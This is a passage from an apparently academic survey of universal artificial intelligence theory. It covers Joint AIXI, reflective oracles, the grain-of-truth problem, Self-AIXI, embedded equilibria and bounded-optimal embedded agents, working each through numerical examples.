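The first factor does not depend on the environment, so it cancels when one calculates the probability of the next percept given the action. The second factor is AIXI's mixture, up to a constant. An agent with this prior can learn about its policy without changing its beliefs about the world. Self-AIXI, a variant that is uncertain about its own policy, assumes this independence between policy and environment.

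The joint mixture contains all of these pairs, since a program that runs a policy against an environment also generates a history. But it gives extra weight to pairs whose descriptions overlap. Suppose a policy and an environment each take 100 bits to describe, and 60 of those bits are the same because another robot in the building runs the same software. Independent weights give the pair $2^{-200}$. A joint program can include the shared part just once, so it needs only about 140 bits, and its weight is about $2^{60}$ times larger. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves more generally that, under a universal prior over whole histories, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

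### An action as evidence

Two hypotheses start with a probability of 1/2 each. Under the first, action $a$ has a probability of 0.9 and yields a reward of 0. Under the second, it has a probability of 0.1 and yields a reward of 1. For a robot vacuum, $a$ could be a left turn, and the first hypothesis could be that a loose wire pulls the robot to the left and disables its dust sensor.

To evaluate $a$, the joint model multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of $a$ under that hypothesis. The results are 0.45 and 0.05, so after normalizing, the first hypothesis has a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The expected reward is 0.1.

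The separated model has two policies and two environments, which form four pairs with a weight of 1/4 each. Choosing $a$ is evidence for the policy that gives it probability 0.9, but that policy is paired with both environments at equal weight. The pairs with a reward of 1 have a weight of $0.225+0.025=0.25$ out of a total of 0.5, so the expected reward is 0.5.

If another action, $b$, earns 0.3 under both hypotheses, the separated agent chooses $a$ and a joint agent that looks one step ahead chooses $b$. The joint agent then becomes more confident that the wire is sound, and its only evidence is its own decision not to turn left. Since $b$ had a probability of 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second, the second now has a weight of 0.9. If the action probabilities stay the same at the next step, the expected reward of $a$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the agent chooses $a$.

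That inference is sensible only if a loose wire would bias the robot's turns. If the robot calculates its turns in a way that the wire doesn't affect, a right turn is no evidence that the wire is sound.

Philosophers disagree about the closely related question of whether an agent should treat an action as evidence about a hidden state before taking it. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) explain that evidential decision theory evaluates an action $a$ using the belief $P(s\mid a)$ about a hidden state $s$, whereas causal decision theory uses $P(s)$. Joint AIXI reasons evidentially. Causal decision theory would give 0.5 in the example, although it would count $a$ as evidence once the agent had taken it. Everitt and colleagues find that each theory earns less than the other in some problems, and conclude that neither is the final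 answer.

Evidential reasoning also makes the anvil problem worse in some cases. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and predict the same percept when the anvil lands. In the first, the robot is unharmed, cleans at the next step with probability 0.5, and earns a reward of 1 if it does. In the second, the blow destroys the processor, the robot makes a cleaning movement with probability 0.01, and the reward is 0. When joint AIXI evaluates the plan "drop the anvil, then clean", it conditions on the cleaning, in effect treating an action it only imagines taking as evidence that it will survive. This raises the probability of the first hypothesis to $0.25/(0.25+0.005)$, or about 98%, while a separated model would leave it at 50%.

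This happens because only the predictions have changed. Joint AIXI includes hypotheses in which damage changes the robot's behaviour, but its planner still treats each later action as the one that maximises expected value, and the device that computes this maximum remains outside the model.

### The copying environment

Solomonoff's predictor learns any sequence that comes from a computable source. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that Joint AIXI's behaviour, like AIXI's, lies outside its own hypothesis class, so its history might not come from such a source. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about which actions such an agent would take, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

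The test environment is simple. It has two actions, 0 and 1, and the agent observes only its reward, which equals its last action. AIXI's mixture learns this whatever the actions are. The joint mixture also has to predict the actions, and for some sequences it never fully learns that the reward is a copy.

The proof comes from an earlier result about prediction. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits are arbitrary, a pattern they considered easy to notice. They were interested in classification, where a simple rule may determine an image's label even though no simple rule generates the images.

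The construction relies on the fact that a semimeasure, such as the universal prior, can give a string's continuations less total probability than the string itself. For a given number $n$, it builds a string bit by bit, starting from the empty string, while approximating the universal prior from below. Whenever the approximation gives one continuation of the string more than $2^{-n}$, the construction adds the opposite bit. Each addition discards more than $2^{-n}$ of probability, so the process must stop. The final string's two continuations together have a probability of at most $2^{1-n}$.

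The string itself is much more probable, because a short program can carry out the same procedure, print the bits as it finds them, and then print nothing more. The program has to specify only $n$, which takes about nine bits for $n=20$, so if we ignore constants the string has a probability of about $2^{-9}$. Its continuations have a probability of at most $2^{-19}$. The predictor therefore gives odds of about a thousand to one that the sequence has ended.

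Lattimore and colleagues join strings of this kind, with $n$ growing, into an infinite sequence and then repeat each bit. A program that prints the original string and stops is easy to convert into one that prints the doubled string but stops just before a copy. As a result, at infinitely many of the places where a copy is due, a fixed share of the probability is missing, so the probability of the correct bit stays below 1 by a fixed margin.

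In joint AIXI, the adversary's bits are the actions and the copies are the rewards. If the margin is 0.1, the probability the model gives the true rewards falls below 0.003% after 100 such places and tends to 0. By contrast, the probability AIXI's mixture gives the same rewards never falls below some fixed positive value.

One mixture dominates another if its probabilities are always at least some fixed positive fraction of the other's. The joint mixture does not dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate the joint one either, because treating actions as evidence should sometimes help.

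The failure is milder than it sounds, because anyone who always bet on the bit to which the predictor assigns more probability would eventually stop making mistakes on this sequence. The predictor's error is to keep predicting that the sequence will end. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that missing probability can be interpreted as total ignorance just as naturally as a chance of death. Neither total ignorance nor a chance of death is warranted in the copying environment, where the rewards never stop and follow a trivial rule.

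Joint AIXI averages its hypotheses and then extracts an environment from the average. Extracting an environment from each hypothesis before averaging, and letting only percepts change the weights, would avoid the problem. Wyeth and Hutter show that the resulting mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint mixture, so it learns the copying environment whatever the actions are. In the example of the two hypotheses, its expectation for action $a$ is 0.5. The mixture therefore contains evidential hypotheses but weights them causally, and an agent that used it would no longer treat its choices as evidence in the way that joint AIXI does.

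### Normalisation

The simplest remedy is normalisation, which rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to 1. For example, if the correct bit has a probability of 0.6, the wrong bit has 0.001 and the rest is missing, the rescaled probability of the correct bit is 0.998. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if a program correctly determines the bits at certain positions from the bits before them, the rescaled probability of the correct bit at those positions tends to 1, even if an adversary chooses all the other bits. They were surprised that normalisation made a difference, because the other results they knew of in the field hold with or without it.

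Wyeth and Hutter prove a convergence theorem for the normalised joint mixture in deterministic environments that belong to AIXI's class and produce percepts forever. The probability that the mixture gives to the actual next percept tends to 1 for every sequence of actions, including uncomputable ones. The normalised mixture is also no harder to approximate than the unnormalised one, since both can only be approximated in the limit.

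A drawback of normalising the mixture is that it leaves no missing probability, which was one way for AIXI to represent its own death. An embedded agent with a normalised mixture can still expect a reward of 0 forever, but it cannot expect its percepts to end.

The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly the agent learns. For AIXI, the total prediction error has an upper bound that depends on the weight of the true environment. Lattimore and colleagues ask whether the length of the rule could give a similar bound for the normalised predictor, but leave the question open.

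### Noisy environments

Few real environments are deterministic. A robot vacuum's wheels slip on some fraction of its turns, and the joint model should learn that fraction even if it can't predict when they will slip. Whether the normalised mixture can do this is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the deterministic result extends to this case.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, answers the corresponding question for a different predictor, and the argument helps explain why the ordinary one has trouble. It considers a hypothesis that applies the copying rule to the rewards and uses the predictor's own probabilities for the actions. This hypothesis would predict the actions exactly as well as the predictor does, and the rewards perfectly. If it were in the class, its positive weight would limit how much worse than the hypothesis the predictor could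 do in total, so the predictor would have to learn the rule. The ordinary class doesn't contain it, because the predictor's own conditional probabilities are harder to compute than the hypotheses in the class.

Kusum instead uses a class of programs that can consult a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs with access to the same device. The borrowed hypothesis then belongs to the class. The resulting predictor learns random partial patterns as well as deterministic ones, and the length of the rule limits its expected total squared error. The theorem is about prediction, but it holds however the unpredictable bits arise, so an agent's actions could supply them. Kusum notes that the question is still open for the ordinary predictor.

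### The claim that AIXI provably fails

These results don't prove that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, because the negative theorem requires a sequence of actions that no program can produce. If the actions in the copying environment were computable, the whole history would be computable too, and even the unnormalised predictor would learn it. For example, an agent that followed the best policy there, which is always to choose 1, would generate only ones.

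Because joint AIXI's policy isn't computable, this argument leaves open whether joint AIXI could harm its own learning. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that it may never produce the adversary's sequences, and they say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. The positive theorem doesn't settle the question, because it concerns predictions along the actual history, not the quality of the actions.

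By definition, AIXI's hypotheses still contain no account of its own calculation. Proving that AIXI therefore fails would require a further theorem about a history that the agent itself would bring about. For joint AIXI, a suitable theorem would show that, in some computable environment, the agent's own choices keep its predictions from converging. Wyeth and Hutter found it difficult to prove anything about joint AIXI, and they think this justifies Hutter's original decision to define a universal mixture over environments that take actions as given.

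## Worlds that contain agents as complex as the learner

AIXI's guarantees apply only when its hypothesis class contains the true environment, and nothing in that class is as hard to compute as AIXI's own choices. An environment that contains a second AIXI therefore falls outside the first one's class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the first AIXI may then never learn to predict its environment, and that two AIXIs playing a game against each other need not reach an equilibrium.

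### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists had already met this difficulty with human players. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which everyone sees all the moves. In 1993 they proved that the players' behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player maximises expected payoff given their beliefs and gives the other players' actual strategies some positive probability, however small. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Kalai and Lehrer called the condition on beliefs a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for players who give every strategy in the class positive probability.

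Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains a best reply whatever weights a player gives to its members. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some step $t$, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks the property, because the best reply may then be to cooperate again after a defection.

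A solution has to be a fixed point, a class of strategies that contains the best strategies for agents whose beliefs are based on that class. Adding missing strategies one at a time doesn't produce such a class. Suppose that agent 1's best strategy is missing from the class that agent 2 considers. Adding it changes agent 2's beliefs, and with them agent 2's best strategy, which may now be missing from the class that agent 1 considers. Adding that strategy changes agent 1's best strategy in turn.

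### Two programs that predict each other

The regress appears even when nobody is uncertain about the opponent's strategy. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, illustrate this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its program, the first player's program runs the second's, which runs the first's again, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

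No cleverer method of prediction can succeed either. If the first player will choose heads and the second can predict this, the second will choose tails. The first can predict that too, so it will choose tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out tails. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop, doesn't help, because players that use one are no longer ordinary programs.

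Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise, but it treats them as special objects. The theorist has to list the players separately from the rest of the game, although a physical player is part of the world like any other object.

### Reflective oracles

Each query to a reflective oracle consists of a program $M$, which may itself consult the oracle, and a fraction $p$. The query asks whether $M$ returns 1 with a probability greater than $p$. If $M$ always stops and returns 0 or 1, the answer is

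$$O(M,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(M=1)>p\\ 0 & \text{if } P(M=1)<p\\ \text{0 or 1, possibly at random} & \text{if } P(M=1)=p\end{cases}$$

The oracle avoids contradictions because it can answer randomly when a probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will return 1 with a probability above 1/2, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the probability were 0.7, the oracle would have to answer 1, so the program would always return 0 and the probability would be 0. If it were 0.2, the oracle would have to answer 0, so the program would always return 1. Only a probability of exactly 1/2 is consistent, and the oracle can achieve it by answering 0 or 1 with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle is consistent in this way for all programs at once.

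A program can estimate the probability of another program's output by binary search, comparing it first with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. It never has to run the other program, so two programs can predict each other without an infinite loop. The search can approximate the true probability to any precision but can't establish that it is exactly 1/2.

To choose between actions 0 and 1, whose expected utilities $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ lie between 0 and 1, an agent uses an auxiliary program that returns 1 with probability

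$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}.$$

This value is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2 and takes the answer as its action.

In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player wins with probability $q$ by choosing heads and $1-q$ by choosing tails, so its auxiliary program returns 1 with probability $q$. The second player's program returns 1 with probability $1-p$. If $p=0.7$, the second player's program returns 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle must answer 0 and the second player always chooses tails. Then $q=0$, so the first player also always chooses tails, which contradicts $p=0.7$. The only consistent solution is $p=q=1/2$, where both programs return 1 with probability exactly 1/2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and all of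 its randomness comes from the oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, as when two people in a corridor must both keep left or both keep right, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. A shared oracle therefore lets the agents coordinate as well as predict each other.

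The environment in this model is a program that may contain other agents, and nothing separates them from the rest of the program. Agent and environment are now machines of the same class. But the deciding agent still has a special position, because it evaluates each action by supposing that the output of its own decision-making component were 0 or 1 while everything else stayed the same. The model therefore still needs a boundary for this agent, and the modeller must identify where that output enters the world.

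### A limit-computable oracle

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, and the first existence proof gave no method for constructing one. Leike and colleagues show that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate its answers. Their algorithm lists all possible queries. At stage $k$ it considers candidate answers to only the first $k$ queries, with each probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It checks whether a candidate is consistent so far by running the programs in those queries for $k$ steps. The algorithm searches a tree in which each candidate refines one from the previous stage, and it converges to a reflective oracle.

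The oracle also has some freedom with programs that may never return an answer. If a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat its probability of returning 1 as any value from 0.3 to 0.6. By dividing the missing probability between the two answers, the oracle turns every semimeasure that such a program defines into a full probability distribution. The resulting class of environments contains all the computable ones. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a Bayes-optimal agent for this class is itself a machine with the same oracle. The agent's prior therefore contains a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

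Researchers call this agent reflective AIXI. It also has an advantage over the original AIXI that is unrelated to other agents. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the limit-computable oracle gives reflective AIXI a randomised algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer. The corresponding result for AIXI with an infinite horizon covers only policies within a chosen margin of the optimum.

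A grain of truth leads to good predictions but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Where mistakes can be permanent, a Bayes-optimal agent may avoid a risky action forever. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If every agent does this in a computable game, the probability that a given agent's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of its best reply tends to 1. The agents don't need to know the rules of the game beforehand.

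Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, correct and extend this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They say that the 2016 paper, which concentrated on unknown games, did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. To solve it, they construct a mixture of all the strategies in the oracle class, and this mixture itself belongs to the class. Players who use the mixture as their belief about their opponents and simply maximise expected payoff, with no artificial exploration, eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

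Several earlier theorems seemed to rule out such a result. One, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions the randomised one plays with more than some fixed probability. The oracle class doesn't satisfy this assumption. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another for games in which a small random real number is added to each payoff. The two actions in matching pennies then almost never have exactly equal values, so rational players don't randomise, and they can't both predict each other and play well. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow perturbations by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle's answers about non-halting programs can be set to make the values of the two actions exactly equal. This removes the contradiction, but convergence to random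 play in matching pennies then depends on exact ties, which the shared oracle has to maintain.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same reflective oracle. They speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. They consider it more sensible when an agent predicts itself.

### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent in 2023. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It has a mixture $\xi$ over environments and a separate mixture $\zeta$ over policies, and after a history $h$ it chooses

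$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\,Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a')$$

where $Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a')$ is the expected future reward if the agent takes action $a'$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI maximises only over the present action.

The example of the vacuum and the door shows how this can change a decision. With two steps left, AIXI opens the door because it assumes that it will respond optimally to what it finds. Suppose instead that Self-AIXI gives each of its two possible second actions a probability of 1/2. Going through the door then has an expected total of about 0.097, compared with 0.099 for staying in the first room, so the robot stays. Once it has learned from experience that it takes the better action 90% of the time, the expected totals are about 0.116 and 0.100, and it opens the door. As its self-model learns to predict these one-step improvements, Self-AIXI can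 include them in its estimates without a long search through future actions.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. Their argument requires the class of policies to contain Self-AIXI's own policy, which is another grain-of-truth condition, but they didn't construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using reflective oracles. The original argument also needs a technical condition on how the agent behaves after histories that its own policy would not produce, and Wyeth and colleagues say nobody has shown that this condition holds for any combination of classes. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids the unproved assumptions by changing the agent. With a small fixed probability, the modified Self-AIXI takes a random action instead of the one it rates highest, and the paper proves that its performance eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.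 A practical drawback is that the agent keeps taking random actions even where some of them are dangerous.

### Predicting a universe that contains the agent

Self-AIXI learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its percepts. Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine the two in a single mixture $\rho$ over hypotheses that they call universes. A universe $\lambda$ gives probabilities to actions and percepts alike, as the hypotheses of joint AIXI do. After a history $h$, the agent updates the weight of each universe once for its own action $a$ and again for the percept $e$ that follows:

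$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad w(\lambda\mid hae)=w(\lambda\mid ha)\,\frac{\lambda(e\mid ha)}{\rho(e\mid ha)}$$

Their convergence theorem assumes that $\rho$ dominates the true universe, which is a version of the grain-of-truth condition. The agent's predictions of the whole future, including its own actions, then converge to the truth with probability 1. The other agents may keep learning and changing, since the theorem doesn't require the world to be stationary.

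This assumption is hard to satisfy because the true universe includes the agent, whose actions depend on its prior and its planning method. Changing the prior therefore also changes the universe that the agent has to learn. Joint AIXI's prior doesn't satisfy the assumption. Meulemans and colleagues give two constructions that do, while covering all computable universes. One uses reflective oracles. The other is the reflective universal inductor, a new object that they prove exists. It predicts universes whose inhabitants may use the same inductor to make predictions.

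One version of their agent optimises over all future actions and ignores its self-model when planning. Another optimises over the next $k$ actions and uses the self-model to predict the rest. As the self-model learns to imitate $k$-step planning, optimising over $k$ actions has the effect of planning $2k$ steps ahead. The self-model then learns to imitate this longer planning, which extends the effective horizon by another $k$ steps, and the process repeats. Under further assumptions, this agent converges to full planning for every $k$.

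The second version also relaxes joint AIXI's assumption that it will choose the best action at every later step. Suppose that in some universes a robot moves erratically after a blow to its processor. A one-step planner includes that erratic movement when it estimates the value of risking the blow.

### Cooperation between similar agents

An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, because its actions are evidence about the universe. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a program plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player receives 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 1 and a lone cooperator 0. If the agent regards the other player's choice as independent of its own, defection has the higher expected payoff whatever the probability that the other player cooperates. If it instead believes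 the two choices will match with probability $m$, the expected payoff is $0.6m$ for cooperation and $0.2m+(1-m)$ for defection. Cooperation is then better when $m$ is above about 0.71, which holds for an exact copy because $m$ is 1.

A universal prior already gives this kind of belief some weight because it favours universes whose agents share part of their design. Meulemans and colleagues define two solution concepts for agents with such beliefs. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are best responses given the true similarities between the agents. The researchers prove that agents with a grain of truth come within $\varepsilon$ of a subjective embedded equilibrium and, under additional conditions, converge towards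 an embedded equilibrium. Both kinds of equilibrium can include cooperation in games where every Nash equilibrium requires defection.

The result shows that such agents can cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will. The convergence theorem covers only the history that actually occurs, so two agents that always defect may keep a false belief about what would happen if one of them cooperated. The conclusion also depends on evidential decision theory, which the researchers chose partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities. An agent that had the same beliefs but reasoned causally would defect against its twin.

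In *Unbounded Embedded Agency: AEDT w.r.t. rOSI*, Cole Wyeth discusses a closely related combination of action-evidential decision theory (AEDT) and Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle (rOSI). The post follows *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* in his series.

### Fixed channels and unlimited computation

All these agents still have fixed channels, since their actions and percepts come from finite sets chosen in advance and alternate forever. Even a universe, which generates both, divides at every step into $\lambda(a\mid h)$, which produces the action, and $\lambda(e\mid ha)$, which produces the percept. The agent no longer has to assume that its policy and its surroundings are independent, but the format of the history still fixes which symbols come from the agent and which come from its surroundings.

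Computation also remains unlimited. A query to a reflective oracle takes no time or energy, and the oracle is outside the worlds it answers questions about, so nothing in them can damage it. Wyeth and Hutter regard unlimited computation as the one serious limitation of reflective AIXI. They say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. An agent that can already compute everything it needs would presumably have little reason to want a faster processor.

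### Environments that respond to the policy

In the standard loop, the environment responds to what the agent has done, whereas a policy-dependent environment responds to what the agent would do, for instance because another agent has predicted its behaviour or read its source code. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing \$1. The opaque box contains \$10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

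Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's policy takes one box, and $\alpha$ the predictor's accuracy. The predictor reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability $p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$. The expected reward is then

$$10\,\big[p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)\big]+(1-p)$$

which increases with $p$ when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, a policy that always takes one box earns \$9 on average and one that always takes both earns \$2.

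Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble finding the better policy. Whatever $p$ is, the predictor has filled the box before the agent draws its action, so taking both boxes earns \$1 more on average than taking one. A learner that estimates the value of each action from experience therefore moves towards taking both, and its average reward falls as the predictor adjusts. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that a value-based learner in such environments can converge only to a ratifiable policy, which is one that takes only actions that are best given how the environment responds to that policy. Here the only ratifiable policy takes both boxes.

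With a reflective oracle, a modeller can easily write the predictor from Newcomb's problem into the world, since any program there can query the oracle about the agent. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues still take both boxes, because they hold the prediction fixed when they compare actions.

Aryal and colleagues instead let their agent compare whole policies. The agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory developed for learners whose hypothesis class doesn't contain the true world. It doesn't have to assign probabilities to everything it is uncertain about, because it can keep a set of possible evaluations and choose the policy whose worst evaluation is best. Infra-Bayesian physicalism develops the theory further and departs more radically from AIXI.

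In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the optimal policy at each level of predictor accuracy. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that maximised the formula above over $p$ would behave the same way, with or without a worst-case rule.

The test of learning is a slot-machine problem with two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The agent doesn't know which arm is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm sometimes loses 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world. The table shows results for the agents that always choose the arm they currently rate higher.

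| Probability that the world is risky | Agent | Agent's initial probability of risk | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 0.650 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0.000 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 0.015 |

In the risky setting, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In the mostly safe setting, its median regret is 39.6, about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to the regret, so this is equivalent to 99 such pulls. Aryal and colleagues attribute the higher regret to the agent never ruling out the risky worlds.

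These slot machines don't predict or respond to the agent's policy, so the experiment tests robustness to a wrong prior but not policy dependence. The implementation handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Nobody has yet used it to show that an agent can learn from experience alone that its environment is responding to its policy.

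## Theories in which the agent is computed by its environment

Reflective AIXI can share a world with other agents as powerful as itself, but nothing that happens in that world can affect the oracle it relies on. Theories of embedded agency go further and treat the agent's computation as one more process in the environment. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents that such a theory has to handle:

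- they have no well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

AIXI has none of these features. The features also depend on one another. An agent can improve itself because it has parts it can change. A large enough environment may contain copies of the agent, and then it is unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

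### An agent that can predict its own choice

An agent that reasons about itself can become unable to compare its actions. Suppose an agent can take a \$5 note or a \$10 note and cares only about money. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the \$10, it assigns probability 0 to taking the \$5. The expected value of taking the \$5 is then 0/0, which is undefined.

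Using logic instead of probability can make the problem worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof that taking the \$5 yields $x$ and taking the \$10 yields $y$. If it finds such a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10.

Given enough time to search, this agent takes the \$5. Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10 it gets \$0". If a proof of $P$ existed, the agent would find it and take the \$5. The first half of $P$ would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true" can also prove $P$. So the agent does find a proof of $P$ and takes the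 \$5, and more time to search doesn't correct the error.

### Agents much smaller than their world

An embedded agent is smaller than its environment, which causes a separate difficulty. Bayesian learning needs complete hypotheses, but the agent can't store even one that accurately describes a world containing it.

A related idea is Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis, which says that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. The agent therefore can't perceive the full state of the world or represent the best action for every state, and it has to decide what to remember and what to forget. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) announces an early talk on the hypothesis by Javed, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes the version he and Sutton published in 2024.

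A world can be big in this sense even if the agent is not embedded in it. For example, a chess program on a phone can't store the best move for every position. The world is always bigger than an embedded agent, because it contains the agent and everything else.

How well an agent can learn depends on how its memory compares with the complexity of the problem. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) proves this for a decision-maker with limited memory facing a series of problems with more and more possible states. If memory grows faster than the number of states, the loss from the best way of learning tends to zero. If memory grows no faster than the number of states, then under an additional assumption the best achievable performance eventually gets worse, even though total memory may keep rising.

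### Bounded optimality

Orseau and Ring develop their theory of embedded intelligence in stages, starting from the universal intelligence measure, which ignores how much computation a policy needs. They point out that an agent built to maximise this measure would compute forever and never act.

In 1995, Stuart Russell proposed bounded optimality, a standard for judging a program by how well it performs on a particular machine. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes the agent function, which maps sequences of percepts to actions, from the agent program that implements it. While the program is still computing, the function outputs a null action.

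Orseau and Ring describe the idea as follows. A machine $M$ runs the program for a fixed slice of time at each step, perhaps a hundredth of a second. If the program hasn't produced an action by then, a default action occurs and the calculation continues in the next slice. The best program is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^M}\sum_{q\in Q}p(q)\,u(h(\pi,q))$$

where $\Pi^M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run, $p(q)$ is the probability of environment $q$, $h(\pi,q)$ is the resulting history and $u$ is its utility.

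Suppose one program for a robot vacuum chooses a turn worth 0.6 in every slice. Another finds a turn worth 1 but takes ten slices, and the robot earns nothing until it turns. The first program averages 0.6 per slice and the second 0.1. On a processor ten times as fast, the second averages 1 and becomes the better choice.

Orseau and Ring combine this with the universal measure by averaging over all computable environments and limiting the program to a fixed number of computing steps and bits of memory. At each step the program outputs an action and the program that will run next, so it can rewrite itself. The robot can now run out of time while thinking, but its processor is still outside the environment, so a flood can't damage it.

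### Code stored in the environment

The next stage, which Orseau and Ring call space embedding, puts the agent's program and memory inside the environment. In their earlier models, the environment could rewrite one or the other. Under space embedding, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program and memory it will have.

Because the environment can write anything into the agent's memory, the model doesn't need separate channels for observations and actions. The environment can write a camera image into memory and read the agent's chosen movement from it. Orseau and Ring therefore rewrite the formula for an agent's value so that it doesn't refer to actions or observations. The history becomes a sequence that alternates between the programs the agent proposes and the programs the environment actually writes. An agent in this model could predict that engineers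 will give it new sensors or faster code, which AIXI can't do even in principle.

Orseau and Ring show that when environments can read an agent's code, no reinforcement-learning agent is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that gives that agent's program a reward of 0 at every step and any other program a reward of 1. The reward depends only on the program, so an agent with one redundant instruction added could act identically and still receive 1 at every step.

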